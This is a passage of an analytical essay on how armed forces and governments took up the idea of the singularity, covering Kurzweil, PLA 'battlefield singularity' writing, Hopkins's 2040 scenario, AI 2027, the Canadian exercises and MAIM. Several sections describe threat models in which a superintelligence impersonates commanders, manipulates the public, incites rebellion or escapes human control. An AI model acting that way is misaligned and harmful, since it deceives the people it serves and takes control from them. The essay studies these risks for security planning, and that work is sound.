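The last two rows come from the same survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events ought to happen at about the same time, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The wording of the question made more difference than the disagreement between Patel and Erdil. The researchers' views were also unstable, since the same kind of survey a year earlier had given 2060 for the first event instead of 2047.

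Patel and Erdil disagree less than their headline dates suggest. AI could match the best experts in every field by 2030 and still take another decade to replace everybody's work, because companies would have to build robots and reorganise around them. But they disagree about the next two years. Patel expects AI to equal the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028, while Erdil thinks there is only about a one in five chance that an intelligence explosion will have made AI better than every human expert by then. If that hasn't happened, Erdil's estimate will look reasonable, but AI could still match the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel forecasts.

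## How armed forces and governments took up the idea

The idea of the singularity first reached the US government largely through Kurzweil. In his 2005 book he says he was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the US Army on its research priorities. The group's discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether his forecasts changed any decision.

Kurzweil had been applying his forecasts to war since at least October 1993, when he wrote the column *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993). In December 2004 he gave a keynote, "Warfighting in the 21st Century", at the Army Science Conference in Orlando. In an interview afterwards, *Robot wars* (Ball, 2005), he predicted that swarms of tiny engineered devices could carry out attacks within a decade. Within twenty years, he said, a commander would tell a swarm to "Take that hill" and leave the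 tactics to the machines. He saw that officers hesitated to give machines such authority, but expected them to grant more of it as the machines improved.

The first of those deadlines passed in 2015 without any such devices. Kurzweil also expected future conflicts to be mostly with small groups and not between states, a forecast that looks much weaker after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war on Iran in 2026. When Ball asked whether the singularity would make war more or less likely, Kurzweil replied, without mentioning superhuman machines, that the Internet spreads democracy and that democracies tend not to fight each other.

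A keynote is the speaker's own opinion, even at an Army conference. The Army also obtained some futurist writing for its own use, including the first version of *Human Performance Enhancement in 2032* (Smart, 2004), which John Smart wrote for a scenario project of the Army's Logistics Transformation Agency. It presented a scenario for military planners and did not state what the Army believed.

### Kurzweil before Congress

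On 9 April 2003, Kurzweil testified before the House Committee on Science at a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The committee had asked him how anyone could anticipate the consequences of a technology, and he answered with the law of accelerating returns (hearing transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003).

Kurzweil told the committee that machine parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. On that trend, a part one micrometre wide in 2003 would measure about 180 nanometres in 2013 and 32 in 2023. Since a common definition of nanotechnology starts below 100 nanometres, he concluded that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. His prepared testimony added that computers would by then exceed the brain's capacity and that researchers would be finishing their work on how the brain operates.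 He did not use the word "singularity" in his oral statement.

Kurzweil advised continuing technological development. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity, and had suggested giving up some lines of research. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would drive the work underground and make it more dangerous. Vinge had similarly argued that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Kurzweil was encouraged that an unregulated industry had kept computer viruses down to a nuisance. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a company can repair its software after an attack but nobody can revive people killed by the first release of a lethal organism. Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection, saying that society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. He also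 thought engineered diseases were the more urgent danger and wanted defences against them developed faster.

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, signed in December 2003, requires the US federal research programme to consider ethical and social concerns. These include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. Unlike a witness's testimony, the Act is official policy, but it requires officials only to consider these concerns.

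In November 2005 Kurzweil presented the forecast to the Council on Foreign Relations, a private organisation with many members who work in foreign policy. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (Kurzweil, 2005), he compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He said he could likewise predict the price of computing in 2010, but not whether a given company or wireless standard would succeed.

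This is a fair account of what his method can do, and it shows why the method is of limited use to a defence ministry. Planners need to know whether a particular rival will have a particular weapon, which depends on individual projects. They could use a reliable price curve to estimate what both sides could afford, but not to predict who would build what or how well it would work.

The numbers also change as other people repeat them. A 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, uses the law of accelerating returns to argue that the Army should skip ahead instead of improving its old weapons, and questions whether it still needs tanks. The article credits Kurzweil with an estimate that technology advanced a millionfold between 2000 and 2007. That would require a doubling about every four months, whereas the yearly doubling he described to Congress gives a factor of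 128 over seven years. It may still be reasonable to question the need for tanks, but the millionfold figure makes skipping a generation look far more urgent than Kurzweil's own figures do.

### A date in a congressional study

In March 2007 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology*, a study that discussed the singularity by name. It appeared under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican, but the economist Joseph Kennedy apparently wrote it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology*. The study was research for legislators and did not commit any agency to action.

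The study takes four stages of nanotechnology from Mihail Roco, who had helped lead US policy on the subject, and adds a possible fifth.

| Period | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Passive structures | Sunscreen that looks transparent |
| 2005–2010 | Active structures | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug |
| 2010–2015 | Systems of nanosystems | Dust that senses people and reports where they are |
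| 2015–2020 | Molecular nanosystems | Devices that travel through the body repairing DNA |
| 2020 and beyond | The singularity | Machines that make discoveries too complex for people |

The year 2020 seems to appear in the study only because Roco's fourth stage ended then. Kurzweil, whose 2005 book the study cites for its account of the singularity, put it in 2045, and the study's introduction mentions futurists who expect it around mid-century. Doctors were not using DNA-repairing devices in 2020 either, so the timetable had already failed one stage earlier.

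The study also gets the mathematics wrong. It claims that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes "almost infinite". That is true of a hyperbola, not an exponential, so the study describes Kurzweil's forecast with the wrong curve.

The Joint Economic Committee's study gives a better list of the assumptions behind the singularity, naming continued competition and demand, computers that speed up scientific discovery, and the belief that technology can solve most present problems. The second assumption is close to Good's argument. The study does not endorse the forecast, and it gives a sensible reason to expect daily life to change more slowly than science. Firms took more than a decade to go from replacing their typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the Internet. An army that has to retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures may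 take at least as long.

### The White House sets the question aside

The White House took up the subject directly in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report describes how machines that design better machines could lead to an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". The council's technology committee agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

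This comes closer to an official American position than anything Kurzweil told the Army or Congress. Alongside its dismissal, the committee recommended funding research on longer-term risks. It also advised dealing with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already posed, as the best way to prepare for larger ones.

The recommendation to start with existing problems holds whatever the date, but the low priority for superintelligence depends on its being decades away. If Patel is right that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, the government had 14 years to prepare, not several decades. A committee that considered such an early date even 10% likely would have had good reason to do more, because laws and institutions can take a decade to build.

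### The battlefield singularity

By 2017 the word had also acquired a military meaning. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported that some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a "singularity" in combat. They thought that as machines made decisions faster and the pace of operations rose, the human mind would be unable to keep up. Commanders would keep final authority but stop taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command. Chen Hanghui is one of the writers associated with the idea.

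Strategists in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) feared falling another generation behind the United States because their forces had adapted slowly to information technology. They expected today's "informatized" warfare to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be as essential as information technology is now. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, senior officers held seminars on what it meant for war. One commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

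Go lacks most of what makes military command difficult. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Commanders work with missing and false information and cannot replay a war. Kania points out that the PLA has no recent combat experience and might struggle to collect the data military AI would need. Some PLA writers also warned that AI was not "all powerful".

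Kania, an independent analyst, published the study with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public Chinese sources, and the writers it covers were mostly giving their own views. Official policy was more modest. China's national AI plan of July 2017 listed command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment among the uses of AI. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI beyond high-level support for innovation, and she doubted that officers agreed about taking people out of decisions. The study's title therefore gives the singularity more prominence than Kania's own judgement does. In its summary, CNAS (2017) says that "certain" PLA thinkers anticipate the singularity, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute carried the same text.

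The PLA's command habits could make it either more or less willing to hand decisions to AI. Its senior commanders tend to keep decisions for themselves and sometimes bypass several ranks to direct a single unit. Generals who distrust their subordinates might welcome AI, but they may be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine. The Communist Party also has to worry about control. Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party. Kania thought a rapid move to full autonomy unlikely. Three years later, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles, though outsiders could hardly tell how sophisticated they were.

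American ideas shaped the Chinese discussion from the beginning. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a US programme to regain a military advantage partly through AI, and apparently took most of their ideas about combining people with machines from American writing. American analysts then reported the Chinese discussion as a reason to reconsider keeping people in control. Because each side reads the other's work, speculation by a few officers can look like an enemy's plan, even though neither military has adopted it.

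### Hyperwar and the change of meaning

The related American idea appeared in July 2017 in *On Hyperwar*, an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The retired Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, an entrepreneur who ran a company that sold AI, described a kind of conflict in which humans would make almost no decisions. They were giving their opinion as private individuals.

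Both ideas rely on the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American colonel John Boyd in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster can act while the opponent is still responding to the previous situation. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had already tried to speed up the loop in the 2000s with Deep Green, a project to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders options.

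Human speed becomes a problem when many missiles arrive at once. If a missile travelling at one kilometre per second appears 30 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to check the target and approve a shot still has time to fire. If ten missiles appear together, the officer has only three seconds for each. The crew can use more officers, fire without checking, or let a machine decide. Kania notes that ship-borne missile defence already relied heavily on automation by 2017. In that narrow task, combat had already passed the point that PLA writers were predicting, and no general upheaval had followed.

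Other tasks would gain much less. Suppose striking a distant target takes 20 minutes of searching, 10 minutes of deciding and 30 minutes of missile flight. If a machine makes the decision instantly, the total falls from 60 minutes to 50. Human decision time matters most when everything else takes seconds, as in missile defence or some cyberattacks. A battlefield singularity would therefore arrive at different times for different tasks, and might never arrive for some.

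The military meaning differs greatly from Vinge's. Kania uses "AI" in her study to mean narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, so the battlefield singularity requires a machine to beat people only at the task in hand. It does not require even Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human mind that merely runs faster, and it does not imply that one machine will design a better one.

The limit on people also differs, because it concerns how fast they react rather than what they can foresee. An officer may know exactly what an air-defence system will do when a rocket appears, because engineers specified it years before, but still be too slow to intervene. People can partly deal with that problem in advance by restricting where the system operates and what it may shoot at, but they have no comparable remedy for a mind whose plans they cannot understand. The two problems overlap when automated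 systems fight each other, since nobody may have worked out how their rules will interact. Kania warned that some uses could escalate a conflict.

### People behind the loop and under it

Writers in American military journals used the word in several ways. PRISM, published by the US National Defense University, ran Marty Trevino's article "Cyber Physical Systems: the Coming Singularity". The military theorist Ben Zweibelson went much further in two articles for Marine Corps University Press, which again connect the question of speed to superintelligence. Both present his own argument, not Marine Corps doctrine, and he calls one of them a "thought piece".

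*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes how people could move step by step away from making decisions in war. Its title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like slow whale sounds.

| Position of people | What they do | What puts them there |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve each important action | Ordinary computer support |
| On the loop | Supervise, and step in when necessary | Machines that sense and react faster |
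| Behind the loop | Follow what the machines have already done | Weapons and swarms too fast for supervision |
| Under the loop | Live with decisions made above them | Superintelligent machines or radically enhanced people |

An air-defence operator is "on the loop" if, for example, the system might shoot down rockets automatically but wait for a person when it detects an aircraft. Zweibelson expects hypersonic missiles and large swarms to push operators "behind the loop". He compares the problem to checking posts on Twitter, which then received more than 500 million a day, or nearly 6,000 a second. No staff could read them all first, so software removed many of them and people reviewed the results. Mistaken deletions can be reversed, and Zweibelson himself says that deleting spam is very different from choosing whom to kill.

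The last row of the table rests on a different argument from the others. People fall behind the loop because they are slow, but they end up under it because someone or something else has better judgement and more power. Speed alone would not put a machine in charge of a government. Zweibelson treats the steps as one progression, and faster weapons could make people more used to handing over decisions. But a military could fully automate its missile defence without coming any closer to superintelligence. The first three rows do not depend on a forecast of a technological singularity, and evidence for them does not support the fourth.

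Zweibelson credits Vinge with originating the idea of the singularity but mostly uses the term in Kurzweil's sense, for people who merge with technology and leave ordinary humans behind. He calls a superintelligent machine in control a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority at the highest level of decision-making. In *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), he writes that such a machine might end war by settling every major dispute. But states that lacked one might also start a catastrophic war against the state that had it, or race to build their own. Vinge described a similar arms race in 1998.

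His stronger claim is that war itself might change beyond human understanding. Humans have written every theory of war so far, so a machine with a different kind of mind might develop one that people could not follow. This extends Vinge's limit of prediction to strategy, and Hanson's objection also applies. Such a machine would still need energy, factories and weapons that obey physics, so generals could understand much about its position even if its plans surprised them.

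Zweibelson expected people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all, and a singleton "decades if not centuries away". His reason was that existing AI stayed within its programming. He wrote that changing a single rule of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* would have defeated IBM's Watson until programmers adjusted it. That argument is much weaker now, because by November 2026 the best model could work out for itself the rules of most of the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3. General AI may arrive sooner than he expected, but a singleton would also require control over every armed state, and progress on such tests is little evidence that AI could achieve it.

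Zweibelson reminds readers who find all this absurd that in 1903, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that flying machines might take up to ten million years to develop. The example is a fair warning against saying "never", but it gives no reason to expect any particular invention.

### The speed claim in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence of how quickly armed forces can strike targets with the help of AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

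The campaign was very fast at a thousand targets a day, but people could still have judged each target carefully. Although that rate averages one target every 86 seconds, ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have had more than 14 minutes for each, and planners may have chosen many targets before the first day. To find out whether people did judge each target carefully, investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each one and how many they rejected.

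The cause of the school strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The role of Anthropic's model Claude is also unclear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Even if both statements are true, they don't establish how much control people had. Someone who formally approves a machine's suggestion without time to check it has little influence over the decision.

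If the officials are right, the school is a poor example of a battlefield singularity. A missile crew has only seconds to act because the enemy's weapon is already on its way. The school could not move, so someone could have checked an old record against a recent image before the attack. Commanders may have had military reasons to strike so many places at once, such as hitting launchers before Iran could move them. But that was a choice, and they could have made an exception for fixed targets.

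## Superintelligence scenarios in security planning

Officers can study missile defence and target selection because the machines already exist. Nobody has a superintelligent machine to study, and forecasters disagree by decades about when one might arrive. Some planners have therefore stopped trying to pick the right forecast and work with several possible futures instead. The method usually has four steps, much like those Vinge recommended in 2005:

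1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most to the decision and that nobody can settle in advance, such as how fast AI will improve.
2. Combine different answers into a few contrasting futures.
3. Test the same plan in each future and find out where it fails.
4. Name the signs that would show which future is arriving, early enough to change the plan.

Suppose a defence ministry wants to run all its communications through one AI-managed network. The plan saves money if AI improves slowly, but if an enemy acquires AI that can break into almost any network, the ministry loses contact with its own forces. Even if planners don't know how likely the second scenario is, they can see from it that they need a backup, which would also help in a power cut. But to decide how much to spend on the backup, they need at least a rough probability, which scenarios do not provide.

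### Major Hopkins's war of 2040

US Army Major Kyle Hopkins (2022) used a version of this method in *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Hopkins asked how an adversary could use superintelligence to replace the United States as the dominant world power. The thesis is not Army doctrine, and its opinions do not necessarily represent the views of the college or any other government agency.

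Hopkins begins with Vinge's 1993 prediction, though he mistakenly calls Vinge a statistician, which was Good's profession. He accepts Vinge's limit on prediction and considers a singularity too great a change for anyone to plan for, so he plans only for the period between the first superintelligence and the singularity. A staff officer can use Vinge's idea in this way if such a period exists and lasts long enough for a war. Vinge thought a very fast takeoff was most likely, which might leave no time for a war.

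The scenario rests on four main assumptions, which Hopkins chose because he thought they would produce the greatest risk:

- AGI arrives by 2035 and superintelligence by 2040.
- An adversary of the United States gets both first and shares neither.
- The owner can control the machine completely, and it has no aims of its own.
- The world of 2040 resembles "Competitive Coexistence", a scenario by the US National Intelligence Council in which the United States and China are rivals but put economic growth first.

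Hopkins took his method from a 2008 guide by Hannah Kosow and Robert Gaßner. In the version he chose, an organisation normally picks a future it wants and writes a story about how to get there. Hopkins reversed this and wrote about a future he wanted the Army to avoid. The guide also calls for a workshop of experts, but he worked alone, with comments from his thesis committee, so the result depends heavily on one officer's sense of what is plausible.

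He first worked out what a superintelligence could do by combining abilities that AI already had in 2022 with those that AGI would need. This gave 13 capabilities in three tiers, each dependent on the one below. Fake video and fluent language, for example, let a machine impersonate people in real time. If it can also tailor propaganda to individuals, it can manipulate their behaviour. With control of networks and the news as well, it can commandeer an army by issuing false orders. The tiers help a defender because blocking a capability at the bottom also blocks everything that depends on it.

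Hopkins then drew four futures for 2040 from two uncertainties, how strongly the great powers compete and how far they cooperate on AI.

| | Weaker competition | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation on AI** | Technocracy: states trust one another and use superintelligence on shared problems | Parity cold war: rivals share the technology, and fear of its use in war keeps them from fighting |
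| **Less cooperation on AI** | Singularity race: states work together on other matters, but each government takes over AI development at home and guards the results | AI-enhanced conflict: states use superintelligence against one another and try to destroy rival systems |

He placed the starting point near the middle of this grid, with fairly strong competition and fairly weak cooperation. He developed only one story from there, "Operation Daedalus", in which the adversary is the head of a technology company rather than a state. He reasoned that private companies were doing most of the research, and that some individuals control more money than many countries produce in a year.

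In the story, protesters manipulated by the machine burn down a rival laboratory in 2036, and every backup of its research disappears. Two years later a newspaper finds hundreds of fake articles under its reporters' names, many urging war with China. In April 2040 a Chinese general and an American admiral each receive a call from a familiar voice and send out aircraft, believing the other side is attacking. By November a phone app is directing armed volunteers in Alabama to surround government buildings. Nine days later the company's chief executive introduces the superintelligence to the United Nations, where it asks the ambassadors to trust it with humanity's future.

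Some steps in the scenario are weak, including the rebellion. Hopkins takes a poll in which 7% of Americans believed extreme conspiracy theories, subtracts the sampling error, and gets about 11 million people. If the machine recruited a tenth of them, he argues, they would greatly outnumber the country's 700,000 full-time police officers. But he has no evidence that a tenth would join, and expressing a belief in a survey is very different from joining an armed revolt. Almost everything in the scenario also requires or benefits from what he calls "network dominance", the ability to enter and control nearly any computer network without detection, so most of the scenario fails without it.

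Hopkins ranked the resulting risks with a matrix used by the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

| What is at risk | The threat | Impact | Degree of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the US homeland | Rebellion, after which the United States can no longer send forces abroad | Existential | Extreme |
| Command of forces abroad | False orders that start a major war | Catastrophic | Major |
| Diplomatic and economic interests | Anti-American propaganda and attacks on embassies and businesses | Catastrophic | Major |

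The ranking combines each asset's importance with the damage to it. It leaves out probability, so "extreme" means only that the outcome would be terrible.

Hopkins's last figure, "Theoretical Future Planning Gap", shows a gap between the war that Army doctrine prepares for and a war involving superintelligence. Doctrine prepares for large battles with conventional weapons, while Hopkins expects attacks on what people believe and whom they obey. He calls the gap significant but gives no way to measure it. His discussion of two assumptions in American plans is more useful. The plans assume that the homeland will be secure enough to send forces overseas, and that an order arriving over a long-distance link really comes from the commander. Hopkins thinks the Army is making both assumptions riskier by relying more on digital systems and centralised command.

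Hopkins also saw why the Army would find it hard to stop automating. A force that gives up automation to protect itself from a future superintelligence could lose to an ordinary rival in the meantime. He therefore recommended research on how commanders should confirm orders if an enemy can alter anything on a network and imitate anyone's voice. That question deserves an answer even if superintelligence never arrives, since in a 2019 case he cites, fraudsters used a fake voice to cheat a chief executive out of $243,000.

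The story in the thesis contains several warning signs, such as research vanishing from separate backups or one company hiring most of the leading AI scientists, but the thesis does not list them. No one can score it the way volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions. Hopkins writes that its full value would appear only if its predictions did not come true, perhaps because somebody had acted on them, but they would also not come true if they had been wrong from the beginning.

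### Plans that assume a rapid explosion

Hopkins assumed that whoever gets superintelligence first can stay ahead, because the machine keeps improving itself. Much earlier, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a 2009 paper by the researcher Carl Shulman, examined what that assumption would mean for arms control. Advocates of the singularity had argued, as Vinge did, that competition would defeat any attempt to slow AI down, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

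Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out three differences. The first is the value of a lead. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States, and American weapons did not become unbeatable in that time. After an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. If research runs 100 times as fast as before, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. If it runs twice as fast, roughly the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, the same lead equals one year. The case for a winner-take-all race therefore depends on a very large acceleration.

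AI development could also cause a catastrophe before anyone used the result as a weapon. Everyone would share that risk, but the winner would keep most of the advantage, so each state would have a reason to accept more risk than is good for the world as a whole. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless competitors to take the lead.

The last difference Shulman and Armstrong describe is that controls on AI would be harder to verify than controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find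 it harder. They overestimated how hard it would be to locate AI projects, because leading AI systems now require huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a few researchers. Inspectors still could not easily tell what the computers inside were doing.

Shulman, Armstrong and Nick Bostrom later put the trade-off between speed and safety into a mathematical model, *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and s is then the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely, to 1, when it considers that as bad as a disaster. If n teams choose without knowing anyone's skill, including their own, the equilibrium is

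$$s = \frac{\mu}{n e}$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when both teams know both skill levels. A team that is slightly behind can then win by cutting a little safety, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. In the example with two teams and full enmity, average safety falls from a half to a third. This is a reason for caution about spying on a rival's AI programme. But real states, unlike the teams in the model, can make agreements, and they would need much the same information to check that the other side was complying.

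The best-known scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025. In its month-by-month account, a fictional American company automates programming in early 2027 and then AI research, China steals one of its models, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the companies slow down and keep control of the machines, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* draws on past trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

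Critics objected most to the model behind the dates. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. As in Ord's example of shrinking generation times, such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, whatever horizon it starts from. The dates then depend mostly on the assumed curve and little on the data.

Kokotajlo's median date was already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared, and by November 2025 he put it at around 2030. The next month, the group used a new model and delayed its forecast date for fully automated programming by several years. The year in the title was always a possibility, but many readers took it as a prediction. The change in dates mattered little to planners who used the scenario to ask what a government should do after the theft of a powerful model, but it was a larger problem for any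 who had tied a budget to 2027.

### Exercises that vary the speed

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa to discuss several possible futures for AI in 2030. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held the exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the organisers considered five rates of progress, from a stall to superintelligence, two levels of human control, and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). They chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations.

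| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Hardly better than today, but more reliable | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
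| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A war that escalates very fast | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

The table shows why a policy needs testing in more than one future. Rapid adoption is good advice if AI stalls, because a country that hesitates falls behind for no benefit. In the precarious precipice scenario, the same policy could make essential services depend on systems that fail together. Better cyber defences would help in both. A way to slow development would be useless in a stall but could be decisive later, and it would have to be prepared in advance.

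Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would justify having plans. They want leading powers to limit AI's role in key military decisions, and they want nobody to build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Their report is not Canadian policy and does not necessarily reflect the views of all the participants or their employers.

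The exercise varied the speed of progress more than Hopkins did, but its choice of scenarios limited that range. The organisers left out futures in which progress stops at AGI because they thought that running many copies of an AGI at high speed would lead to superintelligence almost immediately. This is Good's argument, and they used it as a reason not to examine the alternative. Ord's work on generation time suggests that AI could remain at human level for some time if each new model takes months to train, and officials would then face mass automation without superintelligence. The organisers also assumed that AI would be well controlled in both scenarios that fall short of AGI. A scenario in which moderately capable systems spread widely and remain unreliable would have been at least as useful to a security service.

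The exercise also casts doubt on one of Hopkins's main assumptions, that the technology executive would stay in charge. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think humans are highly unlikely to control superintelligence, at least if it comes soon. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces, listed five problems that AGI could create for national security: a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in power between countries, mass-casualty weapons in the hands of amateurs, machines that act on their own, and instability as states react to these developments. A government can work on these problems without deciding when AGI will arrive or how fast it will improve afterwards. But the list is little help with timing, and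 defences against amateurs may be urgent years before work on the other four problems.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines the competition between the United States and China. The contributors consider whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the period before AGI, when nobody can be sure how close a rival is. They also consider whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction, and they share doubts about traditional arms control. The period before AGI matters to planners because a state could start a war over a rival's breakthrough that was never going to happen. An exercise that begins with superintelligence already in existence would miss this risk.

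### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to keep any state from winning the AI race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In a passage quoted by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, rivals respond to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. This could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by attempting to dominate. The strategy also calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and for using AI to strengthen the country's own economy and armed forces.

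This is an argument by analogy with nuclear strategy and did not come from an exercise. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a defence of the paper by the same authors, adds that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency. An AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only yes or no on whether the project complied with an agreement, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. The defence acknowledges that this needs more technical work.

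Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, objects that *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses too narrowly on competition between states. Companies also compete, and any competition can push people into losing control of their systems or deliberately taking that risk. The strategy could miss a case like Hopkins's scenario, where a private owner has computers in many countries and a rival government has no obvious state to deter.

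Timing is a more serious difficulty. Hopkins argued that once a superintelligence exists, its owner would keep copies in several countries, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them at nearly the same moment. If so, sabotage can work only before the superintelligence exists. If a year passed between the first clear signs and success, rivals would have time to investigate, issue a warning and begin with limited action. If the last stage took three weeks, they would have to strike earlier, on weaker evidence, and might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. MAIM therefore works best when self-improvement is slow enough for rivals to monitor, but it is meant to protect states against rapid self-improvement.

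### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025 the U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, up to and including AGI. The secretary of defence had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the department's chief AI officer. The committee has six duties:

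- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than today's, and for reducing its risks
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, and when
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect commanders
- develop a strategy for adoption and oversight that keeps appropriate human decisions and lets people override the AI
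- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The NDAA section on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is law, unlike Hopkins's thesis, but in it Congress only ordered officials to study AGI and did not forecast that it will arrive. The section does not mention a singularity, require any scenarios, or define AGI. *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a DefenseScoop article on the bill, used a definition from IBM. Without a definition in the law, the committee could report that AGI is almost here or decades away.

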